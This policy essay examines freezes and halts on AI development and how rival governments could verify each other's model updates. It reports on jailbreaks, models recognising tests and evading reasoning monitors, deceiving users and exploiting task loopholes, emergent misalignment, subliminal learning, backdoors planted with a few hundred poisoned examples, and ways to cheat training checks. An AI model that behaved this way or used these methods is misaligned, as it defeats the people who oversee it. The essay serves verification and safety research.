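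Security holes are a more serious problem. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI says it dealt with the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version to confirm this.

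If such a discovery came during a freeze, OpenAI could add a filter that screens requests before they reach the model, because that leaves the weights unchanged, but it could not train the model to refuse them. Any vulnerability that only training can fix would remain until the freeze ended, and the rival's inspectors, who have spent weeks probing the model, would be among the people most likely to know about it. Confirming repairs could also be difficult under an update channel. In this episode, a government institute working with a cooperative company couldn't confirm a repair in time for release, and a rival's reviewers would presumably find it harder.

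The owner might also discover harmful behaviour in the model after the inspection, and this is becoming more likely as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than their predecessors. It adjusted what both models refuse to do, but Mowshowitz reads the results as only a partial fix. If a rival had accepted these models the week before, and the adjustment involved retraining, OpenAI would have had to choose between breaching the freeze and running models with a known weakness.

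An owner can sometimes suppress a behaviour without retraining, by damping internal features while the model runs, as in the dessert-brand experiment. This changes the model's behaviour but not its hash, so the inspector would have to review the damping much as it reviews a software update. The owner also has to know which features to damp. Failing that, the owner can restrict the model to safer tasks or switch it off.

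If a freeze lasts years, being unable to retrain the model is probably worse than losing the index points, because a government can decide in advance how much capability to give up but can't know which faults its model will turn out to have.

### One frozen model or no successors

All the capability losses above are for an owner that can't replace the frozen model with a better one. The owner loses much less if the freeze covers only a single deployed model and the owner may keep developing successors and submit them for inspection. With one replacement a year and no delay for inspection, the model in use would on average be six months old and about 7 points below the frontier, while the owner's laboratory would lose nothing.

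Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that restricts nearly the opposite set of activities. Like Cankaya, they work at MIRI, and they want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval.

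By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per weight for every token. For the March fine-tuning example, with 2,000 texts of perhaps 1,000 tokens each and a model of 100 billion weights, this gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10⁶) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 1/8,000 of the level at which monitoring starts. If the limits apply to each fine-tuning run separately, an owner could freely repair its existing model under MIRI's halt, but not under a freeze on that model.

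| Rule | Retraining to repair the model in use | Building stronger successors |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on one deployed model | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Halt on large training runs | Allowed if the run is small | Forbidden above the limit |
| Both together | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A freeze on one model also gives the rival less reassurance. The rival's inspectors know what the deployed model can do but nothing about a stronger one still in the laboratory. That may be enough for a government worried about how a particular system will behave, such as one that controls part of an electricity grid, but it does little for a government that fears being overtaken.

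### The case for a long halt, and Plan A

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed halt has major downsides, including giving up the benefits of more capable AI and the American technological lead, losses for industry and financial markets, and the risks of leaked secrets and authoritarian abuse. The 10²⁴ limit on training compute is also strict, since DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, each took about four to five times that much to train. People could still use existing models.

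The paper argues that the risks of continuing AI development justify these losses. Nobody can set a model's goals by editing its weights, and current models still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. If AI systems take over AI research, they could produce much stronger systems within months or a few years, and developers might not get a second chance to correct a mistake. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. It argues that governments regulate nuclear power to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. It concludes that development should stop, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

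The argument depends heavily on that 10% estimate. Surveys record what researchers believe, but no experiment has measured the risk. A reader who thinks the risk is closer to one in ten thousand has little reason to accept the halt.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, shares many of MIRI's worries but recommends a slowdown. In its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They declare their computing facilities, and the whole world briefly stops training new models, probably with checks that chips run only existing ones. This phase resembles a freeze on every model at once. Training later resumes under mutual inspection. Companies must disclose their algorithms and give others access to their models, though the project advises against publishing the weights,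 and either government can object to work it dislikes. This later phase is closer to an update channel, but it covers entire research programmes.

The scenario's main argument against a long halt is that treaties don't last. The START agreements on nuclear weapons broke down after about thirty years, and its writers think a halt on AI would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would restart, perhaps under worse conditions. A longer halt also gives a secret project more time to succeed. They would prefer a halt if they thought the deal was stable and that working with stronger models early did little for safety. In the discussion after publication, one of them wrote that a long halt "might even be better than Plan A".

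A reader in the same discussion thought Plan A was too permissive. The reader argued that if researchers can share ideas freely, someone may well publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and inspecting large data centres would no longer help. The reader wanted Chinese and American officials to sit in each other's laboratories and keep new methods secret. Another participant replied that both governments would then have the dangerous algorithm and could each run it in secret. The AI Futures Project answered that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

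In MIRI's proposal for a halt, Scher and colleagues argue that waiting makes any agreement harder to verify, because chips spread and AI research may speed up. That is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that a halt would last for decades.

### Terms that decide who leads

Any of these agreements could fail because it would also settle which side leads, and neither government is likely to accept that.

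A RAND paper, summarised by Clark in *Import AI 473*, considers how the United States should secure a geopolitical advantage as superintelligence approaches. Because so much is uncertain, RAND advises the country to spend money now on keeping its options open, a strategy the paper calls "Freedom of Action". A freeze closes one of those options. According to Transformer, even a seven-month lead matters because it gives the American government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities. A leader that freezes alone would lose that time.

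MIRI replies that a lead is worthless if superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who builds it. Scher and colleagues also try to make the terms acceptable by having the United States and China lead the agreement together and letting each verify compliance by its own means. This should persuade a government that already believes in the danger, but one that doesn't would see only the lead it is giving up.

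Plan A's reply applies more to the party that is behind. The scenario assumes that the United States leads in both models and chips by 2029 and that its lead would compound, so China does better under a deal than in an open race. Plan A gives less explanation of why Washington would sign. It assumes that the American government acts in the best interests of itself and the world, and it predicts that the leading AI companies would resist.

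Who loses most depends on the exact rule. If everyone freezes where they stand, the United States keeps its lead of roughly 8 points for as long as the freeze lasts. If the parties instead agree on a common ceiling at the level of today's best American model, China could keep training until it reached that level, perhaps within half a year. Each government would therefore resist the rule that favors the other.

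A freeze on one deployed model largely avoids the dispute, because both sides can keep building successors and signing doesn't commit either to second place.

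## How would a jointly approved update be submitted, checked and installed?

An update channel would let an owner repair a faulty model without breaching the agreement. The parties would first have to agree on what the owner submits, how reviewers check it and who decides. The closest published text is *Article IV* of a draft treaty that MIRI wrote to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article deals with training runs in general, but the parties could borrow much from it for an update channel.

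### Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty

If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same limits as MIRI's proposed halt. Parties would report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new International Superintelligence Agency before starting it. The ban on post-training would start lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. The draft's introduction describes these numbers as guesses that need more study.

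A report to the agency must contain all the training code and an estimate of the computation. The agency's staff may look at the data under supervision, with a log of their access and safeguards against copying. If a party doesn't show them enough, the agency can refuse the training run. During the run, it can ask for intermediate versions of the model and order a pause if it finds worrying capabilities or behaviour.

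If the agency doesn't respond to a report within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, and the party can appeal excessive delays. The agency also approves some small modifications to the training procedure in advance. For example, an engineer could lower the step size halfway through a run and report the change without waiting another month.

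The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues contains a stricter version of the article. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve a run in writing, so silence never counts as approval. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The training code may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices.

The online draft gives the final say to a council of 15 countries that decides most questions by majority, whereas the paper starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. The paper's version suits a joint review body better, because neither rival would want other countries to outvote it on changes to a model it relies on. But a veto makes it easy to stall, and the parties would have to deal with that separately.

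Neither version asks reviewers to judge, before a training run starts, what it will teach the model. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer limits based on what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Judging an update is easier because the owner can train it first and reviewers can test the result before it goes into use.

A search of arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, turned up no proposal for rivals to review each other's weight deltas, adapters or update datasets, though one may exist elsewhere. The procedure below is therefore an inference that combines MIRI's rules with tools researchers built for other purposes, such as checking a cloud company's fine-tuning of a customer's model.

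### Changes too small for a compute threshold

The March fine-tuning run, like most other updates to a finished model, would fall far below Article IV's reporting line. Training the same 100-billion-weight model on five times as much text, or 10 million tokens, would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token. The owner would need about 1,700 times as much text, almost 17 billion tokens, to reach the line. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that speed, the 10-million-token update would take about six minutes if the model fits in the chips' memory.

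MIRI chose that threshold deliberately, and Scher and colleagues note that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. Their cap on post-training also targets big changes. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many with public weights. A treaty couldn't stop people from using those models, but it might prevent heavy modifications.

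An update channel should require a review whenever the hash of the inspected weights changes, however little computation the change took. A rival that relies on the inspected model needs to know about small changes too, and even a lower computation threshold would miss some of them, because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples takes almost no computation.

### Delta, adapter or dataset

An update changes a matrix W in the model to W′ = W + D, where D is the matrix's weight delta. In a low-rank adapter, D = B × A, and the adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, an adapter of rank 16 contains 0.39% as many numbers as the full delta.

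This also limits what the change can do. For an input x, the updated matrix gives

W′x = Wx + B(Ax)

A reduces the 8,192 numbers in x to 16, and B turns those 16 into an adjustment of the output. The adapter can therefore respond to only 16 features of the input at each matrix. Reviewers have much less to study than with a full delta. But a large model has hundreds of such matrices, and the LoRA add-ons in the dessert-brand experiment were big enough to give a model a hidden objective.

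The table compares the possible submissions for a model with a trillion weights and an update of 10 million tokens. The sizes are rough and assume two bytes per number, a rank-16 adapter on every matrix and four bytes of text per token.

| Submission | Size | What a rival could do with a copy | What reviewers still can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight delta | 2 TB | Rebuild the updated model, if it also has the base | What the owner trained on, and why |
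| Low-rank adapter | 8 GB | Rebuild the updated model from a much smaller file, if it also has the base | What the owner trained on, and why |
| Update dataset | 40 MB | Train the same skill into its own models | The new weights, and any examples the owner left out |

The dataset probably reveals the most, because people can read it. If an owner wants to train away a jailbreak, for example, the dataset may well contain prompts that exploit it. A rival that kept a copy could use them against the old version, which stays in service until the reviewers approve the new one.

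A delta or an adapter is of little use to a rival that doesn't have the base model. This protects an American company that keeps its weights secret, but not the owner of a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

Reviewers would ideally get the dataset together with the delta or adapter, but only inside a room that they can't take anything out of.

### One update from submission to installation

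Before the March update on foreign tax law, the parties' register of approved models contains the hash of the January weights. The owner trains the change on its own computers, then files the hashes of the January weights, the change, the update dataset, the training code with its settings, and the resulting weights. At this stage the rival learns only that the owner wants an update. The owner can no longer swap any of the files without changing a hash.

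Hashes of short records need extra protection. If a record contains only a date and a step size, a rival could hash every plausible combination until one matched. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, so there are too many combinations to try.

The owner then brings the files to a sealed room like the one Cankaya designed for replaying responses. Computers belonging to both sides check the five hashes, add the change to the January weights, and confirm that the new weights have the hash the owner declared. The reviewers read the dataset and check that it produced the change. They also test the new weights, presumably starting with the January questions. Working out how much they can learn about a small change from such tests is harder than any of the checks on files.

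Both sides sign the decision, and only that decision leaves the room. If the reviewers ask for changes, the owner files new hashes and the process starts again.

After approval, the operator takes the change to the data centre, where the January weights are already running. A computer there adds the change to those weights and hashes the result. If the hash matches the approved one, the operator may put the new weights into service. Otherwise the installation stops, even if the weights differ from the approved version by a single bit.

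Replacing a model on thousands of servers takes time, so for a while some users would get answers from the old January weights and others from the new March weights. The operator would have to log which version produced each response.

The operator also keeps a sealed copy of the old weights. Inspectors need it to replay earlier responses, and the owner needs it if the update turns out to be faulty. Because the rival has already accepted the old version, the parties could agree in advance that the owner may restore it at any time and report this afterwards, as with the small modifications under Article IV. They might want an exception for updates that close a security hole, since going back would reopen it.

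Each entry in the register should contain the hash of the entry before it:

entry 2 = hash(entry 1, old weights, change, dataset, code, new weights, decision, date)

where every file appears as its hash. If someone later altered the first entry, its hash would no longer match the one inside the second, and both parties hold copies. After twelve monthly updates, an inspector could trace the current model back to the one that it examined in January.

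Xia and colleagues removed these hashes one at a time from the records of a tiny test model and found that each one was needed. Their checker failed to detect a swapped base model when the base model's hash was missing, and it accepted undeclared training examples when the hash of the training examples was missing.

### Rounding and compression

Computers round the sum W + D, and the rounding can make an honest installation fail. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a weight of 1 receives two approved changes of 0.003, one after the other, each change is lost to rounding and the weight stays at 1. If the operator adds both changes at once, the weight becomes about 1.008.

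Subtracting a change doesn't reliably undo it either. If 0.003 is added to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.996, because the format has finer steps below 1. The operator therefore can't reconstruct the old model from the new one and has to keep the original file.

With an adapter, the computer also has to multiply B by A, so the result depends on the order in which it adds up the terms. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) also point out in *OPEN-1B* that some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, whereas others round after each step. To get the same hash everywhere, the parties would have to agree on the exact program that does the calculation and the kind of machine that runs it. The operator could instead copy the finished weights out of the sealed room, but it may not want to move a complete model.

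Two adapter files with different hashes can describe an identical change to the model. For example, if the owner doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, their product stays the same. The register therefore needs the hash of the resulting weights as well as the adapter's hash.

Many operators run an adapter alongside the unchanged base model instead of merging the two, which makes it easy to switch an update on or off. The register would then have to list approved combinations of adapters, because two adapters that are harmless separately form a new, uninspected model when they run together. Ten approved adapters allow 1,024 combinations, including the base on its own.

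Compression is harder to handle because a 4-bit format has only 16 values within each group of weights. When the operator converts the model to that format, most of the small changes in a light update would disappear, while a few weights would jump to the next value. The compressed model might lack the improvement the reviewers approved or behave in ways they didn't see, so the parties would have to test and register it too, as they would under a freeze.

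### Did the declared data produce the change?

Suppose the owner trains on the 2,000 tax examples in its submission and on 50 more that it doesn't mention. The weight delta would reflect all 2,050, and reviewers couldn't detect the extra 50 by looking at the numbers in it.

The most direct way to catch this is to replay the training. The reviewers start from the January weights, train with the declared examples, order and settings, and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the submitted weights. If the owner used 50 extra examples, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

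Checking a whole frontier model by repeating its training is not feasible. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that a full repeat costs as much as the original training, and that the owner would probably refuse to reveal its data and weights. Both objections are much weaker for a small update, because the files are already in the sealed room and repeating the 10-million-token example would take only minutes on 16 H100s.

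The joint review body could run the final training itself. The owner would experiment on its own computers until satisfied, then hand over the dataset and code, and the review body would train the new weights in the sealed room. This would take about as much computing as a replay, and the reviewers would no longer need the owner's training records.

Training a model is harder to repeat exactly than running one, and the critic of Cankaya's draft still doubted that exact repetition was practical. A checker has to restore the rest of the training state along with the weights. Xia and colleagues save the weights, the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, the state of its random number generator, its position in the data and the step-size schedule. Using this saved state, they replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched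 to the last bit.

They also tested whether replay catches cheating. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model with LoRA for 100 steps and planted three falsehoods in the records: a wrong error value, a wrong update size, and a step that skipped the update. An audit of ten randomly chosen steps found the wrong update size in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Separate, targeted checks of the other two steps found those falsehoods too, and a run with no false records passed.

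Random checks are a poor fit for small updates, though. If an auditor checks s of N steps and k of them are false, the chance of picking at least one false step is:

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of N. For 10 checks in a run of 200 steps, this comes to 5% if one step is false and 41% if ten are. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. An owner might therefore need to falsify only a handful of steps.

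Xia and colleagues tried to speed up audits by concentrating on steps where the reported error or the size of the update looked unusual. This cut the time for an audit by 49% and 67% in two tests in which the cheat had quadrupled the step size. But the method made the audit 38% slower when the cheat had skipped updates, which left little trace in the records. The researchers also decided how many steps to check using knowledge of the cheating that a real auditor wouldn't have. For an update that takes minutes to train, repeating every step is simpler and safer.

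Making training exactly repeatable slows it down. Training the 7-billion-weight model took 13% longer with texts of 512 tokens and 50% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens. The auditor also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the owner, which is a problem for a Chinese reviewer who doesn't trust American chips or an American reviewer who doesn't trust Chinese ones.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed that restriction for a small model. They trained OPEN-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on an NVIDIA or Apple GPU or an ordinary processor, and should get the same bits. To achieve this, the researchers fixed the order of every sum and made all machines round the same way. They also made each random number depend only on a seed and a position, because different chips otherwise draw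 different numbers from the same seed.

The method made training about five times slower than with ordinary software, and seven to twelve times slower on a single server with eight GPUs. That would be a long delay for a big training run, but the six-minute update would take little more than an hour even if it ran twelve times slower. The method does not support Huawei's chips, so someone would have to extend it before Chinese data centres could use it.

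A processor can also imitate the GPU. Badash and colleagues designed their exact reproduction of matrix multiplication for both training and running models, and it worked on three generations of NVIDIA chips. It covers a large part of a replay but not all of it, because training also includes other operations.

These tests are still far from frontier scale. The 14-billion-weight model fitted on a single GPU, while a model with a trillion weights needs many GPUs that exchange partial sums throughout training. OPEN-1B's training ran across many GPUs, but the model was hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. By the usual rule, its training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below Article IV's reporting line.

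Both teams also trained on fixed texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts during training, and the replay would have to reproduce each attempt exactly before it could repeat the next change to the weights. If the tasks involved searching the web, the owner would have to record every page the model saw. Replaying such training is probably feasible, but neither team tested it.

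### Checks that don't repeat everything

Some methods accept a close match instead of an exact one. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed that a model's owner save intermediate versions during training, along with the order of the data. A verifier then repeats selected stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved versions. The original purpose was to show that the owner had trained the model and hadn't stolen it.

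Other researchers soon found ways to produce convincing but false records with less computation. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. One general weakness is that the check tolerates small numerical differences, which leaves room for small deliberate changes. A government that wanted to hide something in an update would presumably try to exploit this tolerance first.

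*OVIG* (2026) argues that exact replay is difficult to deploy when training runs on a mixture of chips with heavily optimised software. Its method instead compares gradients, the directions in which training moves the weights, and allows differences up to a limit based on measurements of honest runs. That may be good enough for a customer checking a cloud company, but exact replay seems worth the inconvenience for a small update between rivals.

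*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that looks for traces of the data in the model. A model does unusually well on an example for a short time after training on it, so a verifier who has the versions saved during training can test whether a given example was used. The owner also commits in advance to the random numbers used in training, so that it can't pick them to its advantage. The method caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research, and some others.

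Donaghy and colleagues object that such statistical checks could miss a backdoor planted with a few examples. The objection is particularly strong for an update of 2,000 examples, because reviewers care about each one.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training with an occasional replay. They tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and report minimal extra work for the owner. A verifier can also use the method to check whether a particular text was in the training data. A reviewer of an update could use this to confirm that the owner had left out a dataset both sides had agreed to exclude.

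### Proofs that keep the data secret

An owner might refuse to show its dataset even in a sealed room, for example because it contains classified documents. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. The owner would publish hashes, or similar commitments, of its data and weights, and prove that training on exactly that data had produced the change.

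*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point for such proofs, because training changes only the small adapter and not the large base. Proofs of each training step can then be combined into one certificate for the whole run.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind and tests it on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. For one training step on a single example, generating the proof took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, depending on the model. Preparing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

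At those rates, a proof for the 2,000 tax examples would take about six days for the smallest model and nearly 19 days for the slowest of the largest ones. Several GPUs could presumably share the work. But a frontier model is many times bigger, and a full update often goes through its examples more than once. A three-week wait might be acceptable for a routine improvement, but not for an urgent repair.

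Another kind of proof shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on examples chosen by the auditor, which avoids the work of covering every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured the computing resources needed for proofs of training for 14 model configurations with up to 13 billion weights, using artificial numbers in place of real models. A proof of the final score is less useful for an update channel, because a model that the owner had also trained on 50 undeclared examples could reach the same score on tax questions.

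If the other side's reviewers aren't allowed to read the dataset, they learn little about what the change does from a proof that the dataset produced it. They could ask a third party that both governments trust to read the data, or fall back on testing the new weights. A zero-knowledge proof makes most sense when the reviewers can read most of the dataset and the owner needs to hide only a small part.

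Even when reviewers can read everything, a matching replay doesn't show that the training data is safe. Xia and colleagues explicitly place harmful examples that the owner has declared outside their system's scope, because the system would correctly confirm that the training used them.

### Secure chips or a secure room

Secure hardware could do some of this work. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved software and signs a record of what it ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how two countries could agree on a program and run it there without either seeing the other's secrets. In an update channel, that program could train the model on the declared data and sign the hash of the result. The training would run at close to normal speed, and reviewers wouldn't need to repeat it.

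But they would have to trust the chip, and whether they can is as doubtful here as under a freeze. *OVIG* describes signed hardware records as important but incomplete protection.

A guarded room with computers from both sides relies less on the chips. Baker and colleagues say engineers still need to work out how to build small clusters that both parties can physically secure, and how to test for code and data designed to fool a partial replay. MIRI's report calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but that remark concerns samples from the largest training runs, and a room for checking updates might need only a few dozen chips. The room would also have to hold the owner's complete weights, so the owner would need to be sure that nothing could leave.

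## Can reviewers tell what a small change will do?

A successful replay shows that the declared examples produced the March weights, but the joint review body still has to decide whether those weights are acceptable. Experiments since 2025 give good reasons to distrust the argument that a change is too small to worry about. The owner will probably make that argument, pointing out that it trained on only 2,000 examples about tax law, or that the adapter it submitted has less than 1% as many numbers as the model.

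### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers and users wanted. For example, it gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never answered like this.

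Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, then produced the effect with the smallest adapter that the format allows. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a follow-up about how robust the phenomenon is, uses a similar set-up. It trains a single rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice without changing any of the original weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. The adapter contains fewer than 20,000 numbers, or less than one for every 700,000 weights in the model. The set-up also multiplies the adapter's output by a large factor, so these few numbers can still strongly affect the model.

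A review body therefore can't approve changes just because they fall below a certain size. It is less clear how often small changes go wrong. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect tended to be more severe in larger models, which is a concern for frontier models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found emergent misalignment in all four of its models after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. One of the four had behaved much better than the others beforehand, but this gave it no real protection, so inspectors who find that a model behaves well have little reason to expect it to withstand a bad update later.

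Some of this disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. A joint review body would do well to agree on its questions and scoring before it sees an update, and to report each kind of behaviour separately.

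The owner can reduce the risk of misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of task performance. Smaller training steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Reviewers could therefore ask for intermediate versions of the model, as the agency in MIRI's draft treaty is allowed to do, and approve an earlier one.

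Reviewers should be more careful with updates presented as repairs to a misaligned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments in which three mitigations that developers use in practice made misaligned behaviour less frequent, but made what remained depend on particular contexts. A reviewer who asked only ordinary questions might miss it and conclude that the repair had worked completely.

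### Is it enough to read the training data?

Reviewers can easily object to insecure code or reckless financial advice once they have read it, and a small update is short enough to read in full. The 10-million-token dataset from the earlier example contains about 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take 500 hours, or about a week for a dozen people. A reviewer might not guess that training on bad investment tips would make the model hostile on other subjects, but would probably still reject the dataset.

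A model can also learn things from a text that no reader would find in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

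*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. The teacher had learned to count the letters in words, and the student trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated-looking prompts. In the better of two set-ups, the student reached 59.8% accuracy on letter counting, compared with 26.6% for a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers to the same prompts. According to the paper's subtitle, backdoors can also pass this way.

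The effect has limits, though researchers disagree about where they are. In *Beyond Owls*, a student built on a different base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron, learned nothing from the teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control, though it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences for an animal passed in both directions between two small models, one with 160 million weights and the other with 410 million. Because their sizes differ, they can't have started from the same weights. A slight preference may pass between models more easily than a skill does.

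*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) independently confirmed the basic effect, though it was stronger for some traits than for others and nearly absent in one of the models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, at least in its title, attributes the effect entirely to low-rank adapters. If that is right, full fine-tuning would be safer, but an update channel that accepts adapters would still have the problem.

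Reviewers who have the base model may be able to predict which traits could pass through training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to bring out each trait directly by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal values while it ran. The traits this didn't bring out, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, didn't pass through training data either.

These results suggest that an update dataset should record who or what wrote each example. Text written by people or by the accepted January model is probably less risky than text written by a newer model in the same family. Avoiding the newer model's text would be inconvenient, because developers often improve a model by training it on the answers of a stronger model in the same family.

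An owner could also hide a few plainly bad examples in a large dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many are needed. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on up to 260 billion tokens. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

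Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of bad examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Nobody has shown that the same number would work for a frontier model or for subtler behaviour.

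For reviewers, the lesson is that a low percentage of bad data is no comfort. If they read a random 5% of a dataset that contains k bad examples, the chance that they see at least one is:

1 − 0.95^k

If reviewers read only a sample of the dataset, the sample is practically certain to include at least one bad example when there are 250, but has only a 40% chance when there are ten. Reading the whole dataset would solve that problem, provided that reviewers can recognise bad examples. But an owner can make harmful training data look harmless, so a dataset may be unsafe even if reviewers find nothing wrong with it.

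### Comparing the model before and after

Unlike most auditors, the reviewers already have a version of the model that both sides accepted. They can run the January and March versions on the same text and study only the differences.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, to their versions before fine-tuning. Each had been fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. The researchers ran both versions of each model on the first few words of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, its output drifted towards the subject of its training, whatever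 the user had asked about.

They gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it what each model had learned. The agent could try five prompts on both versions, and it got the broad subject right for 91% of the models. The best agent without the clues got it right for 39%, with 50 prompts. The agent with the clues identified specific details well for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

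These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. Nobody had tried to hide the changes. All 33 models had something to find, so the 91% doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag an update with nothing to find. The traces also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. When half the data was unrelated, the agents generally could no longer name the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

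*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score at each point in a text. The method runs both versions on about 1,000 ordinary texts, records which tokens' scores rose most between the two versions at each point, and lists the tokens recorded most often. It outperformed Minder's method at every ratio of unrelated text to training data tested, including two to one. Because it needs no access to the model's internals, an owner may find it easier to accept.

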